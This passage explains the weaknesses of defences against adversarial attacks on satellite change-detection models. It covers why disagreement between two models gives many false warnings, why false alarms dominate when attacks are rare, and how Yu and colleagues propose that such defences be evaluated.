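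A second model with a different encoder might catch more attacks. The attacks that Yu and colleagues tested rarely transferred between models, so an attacked model and an independent one should disagree strongly. But models also disagree when neither is attacked. Without an attack, the six models' semantic-change F-scores were only 45% to 61% on the Hi-UCD images, compared with 80% to 92% on LandsatSCD, so a check based on disagreement would probably raise more false warnings on Hi-UCD. An attacker who knows about the defence could also optimise against both models at once.

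When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate check can produce far more false warnings than real ones. If an agency compares 10,000 pairs of tiles a month and one is under attack, a check that wrongly flags 2% of clean pairs will produce about 200 false warnings and at most one correct warning. A useful test of the check would include clean pairs with snow, floods and new construction, since these are likely to cause many of the false warnings.

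Yu and colleagues recommend testing a defence against attacks on the land-cover maps, the change mask and the final maps, where the attacker has access to either image or both. Protecting one part may not be enough, because errors can spread between dates or appear when the model combines its outputs. The results should also give separate rates for hidden, invented and mislabelled changes. For example, a defence that makes a model mark fewer changes could reduce invented changes but make a new hangar easier to hide.
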